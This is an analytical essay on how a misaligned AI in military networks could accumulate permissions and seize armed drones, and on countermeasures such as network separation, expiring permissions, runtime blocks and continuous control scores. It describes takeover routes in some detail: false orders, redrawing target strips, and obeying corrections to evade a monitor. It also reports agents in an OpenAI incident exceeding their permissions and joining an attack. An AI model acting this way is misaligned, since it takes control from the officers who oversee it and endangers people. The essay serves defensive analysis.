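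Some people close to the events are more alarmed. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the independent investigators, suggests that it might be the last such warning. That seems too strong, given how many lesser incidents surfaced within weeks. But in July the agents' owners learned from the agents' behaviour that they could reach much more than their narrow permissions suggested. An army that wants to know what its AI can reach therefore has to test the connections instead of reading the permissions.

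### Separate networks and separate codes

The best argument against worrying about network-wide access is that no network covers a whole army. Armed forces keep secret and unclassified material on separate systems, and many weapons have their own control links. Suppose the imaginary army divides its 20 units evenly among five unconnected networks. An AI with full control of one network could then command 400 drones, too few for the 600 attacks it needs, even if every drone obeys.

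Separating networks matters as much for R. The AI can't keep the loyal companies in barracks if they take their orders over another network. If they share a network with the 400 drones, R could fall to 240, so 60 per cent of the drones would be enough. An army that can split its network only once should therefore separate its armed drones from the forces that would have to stop them.

Incompatible equipment gives similar, unplanned protection, because a drone can't obey false orders in another maker's format if it can't read them. But armies regard this incompatibility as a defect and are paying for orchestrators and common software to remove it. There is similar pressure to connect separate networks, since staff who tire of copying information between them have a reason to let an AI system do it. A system with accounts on all five networks is no longer limited by the separation between them.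 The assistant that Pistillo and colleagues describe had a dull job but could read material at three levels of secrecy.

The agents in the OpenAI incident were also in separate environments, and they came into contact through a service that all the environments used. A well-run secret network has fewer shared services than a research laboratory, and often no route to the internet, so the comparison suggests only that a weakness is likely to be in whatever the separate parts share. In an army, that might be the supplier of updates, the system that issues credentials, or a maintainer that looks after all of them.

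Weapon-release codes are a further barrier. If a drone's warhead won't arm without a code that an officer keeps on paper, an AI with complete control of the network can fly the drone but can't arm the warhead by itself. It could still crash the drone into something, or use a false order to persuade the officer to enter the code. The false order is less likely to work if the officer must hear it from a person she knows. Codes also take time to enter, so militaries are less likely to use them for weapons that must respond within seconds, such as a ship's defensive gun.

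Nuclear forces are the strongest case for the sceptic. States guard them separately, trust few people with them and have always feared interference with their controls. An AI that took over a brigade's network, or even all of an army's drones, would not gain any nuclear weapons. It might still influence what the people in charge of those weapons believed, if some of their information came from a network it controlled. The AI could not order them to launch, but they could be relying on false reports when deciding whether a foreign power had attacked them.

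## How separate permissions add up and whether they can be withdrawn

An army rarely gives an AI system all its powers at once. The intelligence staff may buy an AI adviser, another office may add software that assigns drones, and a field commander may later let the drones fire without asking for approval. Each of them can make a sensible decision about their own system without anyone having decided on the combination.

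### Three sensible grants and one shortcut

Suppose the imaginary army with 2,000 single-shot drones installs an AI model in spring to advise its headquarters. The model reads reports from scouts and cameras and marks the likely positions of enemy armour on a map. An officer accepts or rejects each mark, an operator sends a drone, and an operator releases the weapon. If the model marks some of the army's own tanks as enemy ones, people have three chances to prevent the attack.

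In summer the army buys an orchestrator that runs on the same model. The orchestrator takes the accepted marks from the map and sends the drones itself, but an operator still releases every weapon.

In autumn the enemy jams the radio links so often that operators miss most of their targets. Commanders therefore give the drones standing permission to attack any armoured vehicle inside certain strips of enemy-held ground. Officers stop reviewing individual targets. Twice a day the model proposes new strips to match the map, and a major approves them.

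By winter the front is moving too fast for the major to keep up, so a technician links the strips to the map so that they update automatically. The table shows how many actions people must take for the army to make 100 attacks in a day.

| Arrangement | What people must do | Human acts |
|---|---|---:|
| Advice only | Accept 100 marks, send 100 drones, release 100 weapons | 300 |
| Orchestrator added | Accept 100 marks, release 100 weapons | 200 |
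| Standing permission added | Approve the strips twice | 2 |
| Strips update automatically | Nothing | 0 |

Under the standing permission, no human has to act before each attack. The major's two approvals still give the army a chance to notice a strip that crosses its own depot, but the technician's shortcut removes that chance. The model can then change where the drones will fire by moving the front line on the map. The drones would still attack only armoured vehicles, so they might spare the defence ministry, but they would attack the tank companies that came to defend it.

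The shortcut helps a misaligned model more than any of the three grants that officers debated, but the army may never have recorded it as a grant of authority, because the technician only connected two programs.

Using one model in every role also removes a check. An orchestrator built on another company's model might flag a mark that conflicted with its own analysis of the camera feeds, whereas the same model would probably repeat the original judgment. Different models can still pass errors along. Richard and colleagues describe how a mistake can seem more authoritative each time an agent relays it, so that a "possible tank" in a scout's report might become a tank in the summary and a target in the tasking order.

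They also describe an experiment in which an attacker tried to get harmful output from two AI models. Each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone, but the attacker succeeded 43 per cent of the time by using them together. Although the experiment did not involve a military system, it is good evidence that an army can't establish the safety of a combination by approving each part. Richard and colleagues suggest reassessing the whole system whenever an agent joins it or its structure changes. In the example, that would work only if the technician reported the new link.

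### A thousand systems or a thousand copies

In a common-mode failure, many systems fail in the same way at once because they share a component. Suppose an army has 1,000 AI systems, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, an average of one will fail each day, and on about 37 per cent of days none will. The chance that 100 or more fail on the same day is below 1 in 10^160.

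Now suppose all 1,000 are copies of one model, and they all fail when a cue reaches the whole fleet, such as an unusual phrase in the morning's orders, but only then. If the cue has a 0.001 probability of appearing on a given day, the average is still one failure a day, so an army that recorded only the average would see no difference between the two fleets. But the copies have about a 31 per cent chance of all failing together at least once within a year.

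Real systems would fall in between. If a tenth of each system's failure probability came from a shared cause, all 1,000 would still fail together about once in 27 years (a probability of about 0.0001 a day). A small shared weakness therefore matters far more than the many separate faults that technicians repair every week.

A shared fault could crash a thousand drones on the same morning without giving an AI any force to use. A takeover would need many copies to have compatible goals, choose useful targets and act at about the same time. Copies of one model may have different memories, instructions and information, and one copy might pursue its own unit's results while another pursues something else. In OpenAI's July incident, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

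This is a good objection to assuming that the copies in every fleet would secretly conspire together. It is weaker when the copies see the same evidence and so reach the same judgment, and weaker still when an orchestrator coordinates them. A takeover also wouldn't need every copy, since 600 of the 2,000 drones in the earlier example were enough to hold off the loyal forces.

An army can also buy from several suppliers, which Richard and colleagues recommend because fleets built on one or two models can fail together in ways that tests of a single system can't reveal. In the table, the 2,000 drones are divided equally among independent models, and each model has a 0.001 chance per day of turning all the drones it controls against the army.

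| Number of models | Drones per model | Chance that at least one model fails | Chance that at least 600 drones turn |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.02 | Practically zero |

A second supplier makes the army less safe by this measure, because either half of the fleet is large enough on its own and there are now two models that might fail. Dividing the fleet starts to help with four suppliers, because no single model then directs as many as 600 drones. If false orders kept most of the loyal companies in barracks and 240 attacks were therefore enough, the army would need at least nine suppliers.

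Few armies would want to test, maintain and train people on nine models. The suppliers might also train the models on similar data or build them on the same underlying model, in which case their failures would not be independent. It may be cheaper to give each group of drones separate limits that no model can change.

### Calling the authority back

Richard and colleagues say that a person can act as a control only with the awareness, authority and time to intervene. Suppose a lieutenant suspects one night that one of the strips now covers a friendly depot. She can't check this on her screen because the model drew the map, so she phones a sentry at the depot. She may also need to work out what the system has been doing all night. Research that Richard and colleagues review found that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at recovering when it fails, partly because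 people who only monitor it notice failures later.

If she is right, she has to find someone who can stop the drones. The intelligence staff can switch off the adviser, another office can stop the orchestrator, and field commanders can cancel the standing permission. If she calls the intelligence staff, they may switch off the adviser within a minute and think the problem is solved. But each drone has already stored the latest strip and can still fire inside it. The army needs one duty officer who can withdraw all three grants, and a list of everything that officer must switch off.

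If the order then reaches only 99 per cent of the 2,000 drones, 20 remain armed. A correction to the map may also be incomplete, because the false mark may survive in summaries, plans and the memories of other agents. Richard and colleagues describe methods for tracing and repairing these copies, but say that harm can accumulate before every copy is corrected. An orchestrator might therefore keep sending drones to the marked location after headquarters deletes the mark from its own screen.

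Even a stop order that works perfectly may do the army too much harm to be worth giving. Because the same model does several jobs, switching it off takes away the staff's map and the drones' assignments together. The commander has to weigh the harm from stopping against the harm from continuing. If a misaligned model would do 100 units of harm and stopping in mid-battle would do 20, she should stop only if she thinks the chance of misalignment exceeds 20 per cent. If her staff have practised working without the model and can limit the harm from stopping to 2 units, that threshold falls to 2 per cent.

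Early evidence of misalignment will probably be weak, such as an odd message or an unexplained movement. An army that can fight without its AI can act on that evidence, but one that depends on its AI to fight will wait for proof, and by then the model may have done most of the harm.

The legal power to withdraw an AI's authority does little to reduce dependence on the AI. A commander can cancel a permission, and a court can uphold a ministry's right to drop a supplier, as the appeals court in Washington did with Anthropic, but neither decision makes staff better at working from paper maps. Withdrawing the authority in practice also requires spare operators, other sources of information and regular exercises with the AI switched off. These cost money every year and will look like waste if nothing goes wrong.

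### What testing can establish

Ideally, armies would find bad combinations of permissions before deploying them. Richard and colleagues assessed how well testing can do this by screening 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, extracting 240 testing practices, and interviewing a dozen experts. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken.

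| What testers assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| A sample of cases can represent the system's behaviour | The agent can combine its tools in new ways |
| Testers know what information the system will receive | The agent chooses some of its own sources |
| The connected systems stay the same | Staff can add tools and other agents after testing |
| Repeated trials come from a stable process | A small early difference can change every later step |
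| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory can change behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent may change its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents give one another inputs that nobody tested |
| A person can supervise the system | The agent may act too fast, or too obscurely, for the person to follow |

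Testers normally offer a claim, evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak part. For example, an orchestrator might complete 500 exercises without an error and then gain access to a second fleet. The record of those exercises would still be accurate, but it would support a claim only about the earlier arrangement.

They conclude that testers can still support narrower claims if the methods mature. A tester might show that an orchestrator with certain tools stays within a stated role, or that a separate program blocks any order to cross a river. It is much harder to show that the orchestrator will pursue the commander's aims in every war.

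To be 95 per cent confident that a failure has a probability below 0.001, a tester also needs about 3,000 independent trials without one. Running 1,000 copies through the same exercise three times doesn't count as 3,000 independent trials, because a cause shared by all the copies has only three chances to appear. If the cue that triggers the failure never appears in exercises, more trials won't reveal it.

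Some testers use another AI model to judge an agent's record. Richard and colleagues cite research in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. A misaligned agent that wrote persuasive explanations might be rated higher for the same conduct. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to explore and sort results, but not to certify a system.

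The review covers only public documents, so secret programmes may already do better. The researchers inferred the eight weaknesses from how agents and tests work, without trying the tests on a military agent. They noted that human supervision is difficult but did not assess remedies. The review therefore gives good reasons to distrust broad assurances but doesn't show that any particular system is unsafe.

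Some evidence can come only from systems in service, so someone has to keep monitoring them. Three of the ten officials in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would do this for their project, though a plan may have existed. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Even if GAO had picked its ten at random from these, the share of officials across all of them who didn't know could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

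GAO's findings about coordination may matter more for permissions that add up across offices. A body like the Pentagon's working council on responsible AI would be a natural place to notice that three offices were each granting part of a larger power. Military Times reports that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still lacked a charter setting out its duties. Officials from four parts of the department said that closer cooperation could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The director of the GAO review told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the guidelines come from a memo and are not binding. Most of the ten projects had nevertheless taken at least initial steps to follow them.

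### Minimum permissions, expiry and runtime limits

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish what an AI can do from what it is permitted to do. Their Apollo Research report recommends giving each system only the permissions its task requires, and reviewing those permissions at set intervals and whenever the risks change. They report no trial of this rule with military agents.

The imaginary army could follow the rule, giving each system only the permissions its task requires, and still be in danger. Its adviser needs to mark the map, its orchestrator needs to send drones, and its drones need to fire when the radio fails. Together, these permissions could let the systems go from a report to an attack with no human decision. To catch this, someone would have to apply the rule to the whole sequence and ask which step must stay with a person.

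Time limits make withdrawal the default. Suppose each drone's permission to fire lapses after 15 minutes unless an officer renews it. In the earlier example of 2,000 drones with ten shots each, an AI that blocked the stop order for three hours could make 20,000 attacks. With the time limit, each drone could make only three attacks, so the total would fall to 6,000. The limit wouldn't reduce attacks by single-shot drones, because each needs only five minutes to attack.

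For expiry to limit an AI, the drones would have to check their own clocks and accept renewals only from people. Even if staff renewed permissions by unit rather than by drone, 20 units would need 80 renewals an hour. Tired staff might ask the orchestrator to handle them, which would remove the protection. The enemy could also disarm the drones by jamming the renewals. Longer permissions reduce these problems but give an AI more time to misuse them.

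Richard and colleagues propose a different kind of expiry, in which test results stop being valid under stated conditions and a named person or office is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They borrow the idea from fields such as aviation, nuclear energy and medicine, and say that findings from other fields have not been tested in command and control. An army could combine the two kinds of expiry, so that the drones' permission ended when the test results supporting it were no longer valid.

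Runtime limits have had more testing. A separate program checks each action a model proposes and blocks those that break a rule. Richard and colleagues report that researchers have tested such programs on benchmarks and on commercial software add-ons for agents, though under a narrow range of conditions. Some methods guarantee only a certain probability that an agent will comply. An orchestrator that made 96,000 assignments a day and complied 99.9 per cent of the time would break the rule 96 times a day. A strict block is better for precise rules, such as a ban on arming near the capital, but it can't enforce a vague instruction to respect the commander's intent.

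### A running score for human control

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes measuring human control continuously during a mission. The score, Q, is the lowest of six measures, each between 0 and 1:

Q = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

The six measures cover whether the agent understands orders as people meant them, whether corrections change its behaviour, and how closely its beliefs match the operator's. They also cover how much of its allowance for irreversible acts remains, how recently the operator checked its state, and what share of a swarm still responds properly. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so good results on five can't hide a bad one on the sixth. The mission continues normally if the score is above 0.8. Below 0.6 the agent may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 it must go into a safe state, for instance by returning to base.

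Sahoo illustrates the score with a hypothetical example of eight surveillance drones at a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere, and the score drops to 0.58. The commander then resets that drone's disputed beliefs, and by minute 45 the score has risen to 0.86. The numbers are made up, and Sahoo reports no trial with real drones.

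Measuring whether corrections work is useful because an agent that says "understood" and then does less than half of what it was told might otherwise pass for obedient. But a misaligned AI waiting for an opportunity could obey every correction and keep a nearly perfect score. Sahoo proposes sending small test orders that look routine, but such an AI would obey those too.

The allowance for irreversible acts is more useful against an AI of this kind, because it doesn't depend on good intentions. Each action uses between 0 and 1 of the allowance, and authorising a weapon release uses 1. Sahoo's eight drones share an allowance of 25. If the imaginary army enforced the same total across its 2,000 drones, they would have to pause after 25 releases, far short of the 600 attacks the AI needs. Drones cut off by jamming couldn't keep a common count, so the army would have to divide the allowance among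 the drones beforehand. Moving 600 drones to the capital would use almost none of the allowance, because the drones can fly back.

The thresholds also need work. A drone that has used slightly more than 40 per cent of its allowance scores below 0.6, so it loses the right to take irreversible actions long before the allowance runs out. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration and that monitoring them could overload operators. An enemy could also use false data to lower the score and ground the drones. An army could adopt the allowance without waiting for the rest of the score.

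### How a war could widen permissions

In the imaginary army, jamming led to the standing permission and a fast-moving front led to the shortcut. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines such pressures in wars that are not between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a smaller state. It cites a count of 61 conflicts involving states in 2024, the most in a series that begins in 1946.

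They suggest that these wars could increase the danger from misaligned AI in three ways. Governments short of time and resources may deploy systems before making them safe. In a long war, a state that has lost officials and officers may have AI systems do their work, and give those systems more information and power than before. Fighting can also make a developing problem harder to notice, explain and stop, particularly when many people and AI systems are interacting.

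Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and do not quantify it. It applies only if the countries or groups involved obtain highly capable AI. Armies at war may prefer a predictable system to a slightly faster one, since an unreliable weapon can kill people on their own side. AI used for monitoring could make problems easier to spot, and AI that helped officers instead of replacing them might reduce the risk.

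Pressure for speed already exists without a long war. KJZZ reports that in January Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment". An army that wants to resist such pressure could decide in peacetime which permissions a commander may widen in an emergency, and have each expansion expire unless a different officer renews it. Without such a rule, an emergency permission may last for years because nobody is responsible for cancelling it.

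Stix and colleagues argue that pressures of this kind, together with more capable AI, will probably bring society to a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI has, or could get, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a catastrophic loss of control. The loss of control would then need only a trigger, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They expect most paths from this state to end in disaster eventually.

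This argument relies heavily on the word "eventually". If the chance of disaster stays at 1 per cent a year, it reaches about 63 per cent over a century. But if people learn enough each year to halve the risk, starting from 1 per cent, the total over all future years is only about 2 per cent. Disaster can therefore remain unlikely even if the danger never quite disappears. Stix and colleagues call their case theoretical, offer no estimate of the risk, and accept that layered safeguards might hold the danger off indefinitely. But they argue that any change in a system or its permissions can raise the risk again, so nobody can assume that it will keep falling.

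Their idea of a trigger also includes faults that would not lead to a takeover. They mention older language models that, when asked about an odd string of characters, explained the word "distribute" instead. A similar fault in a weapon could kill people, but it would not produce a planned campaign or lasting control. Misalignment is the most important trigger for an AI takeover, and an army can limit what misalignment could set off without first solving the alignment problem. The imaginary army could start by disconnecting the strips from the map and giving them back to the major.
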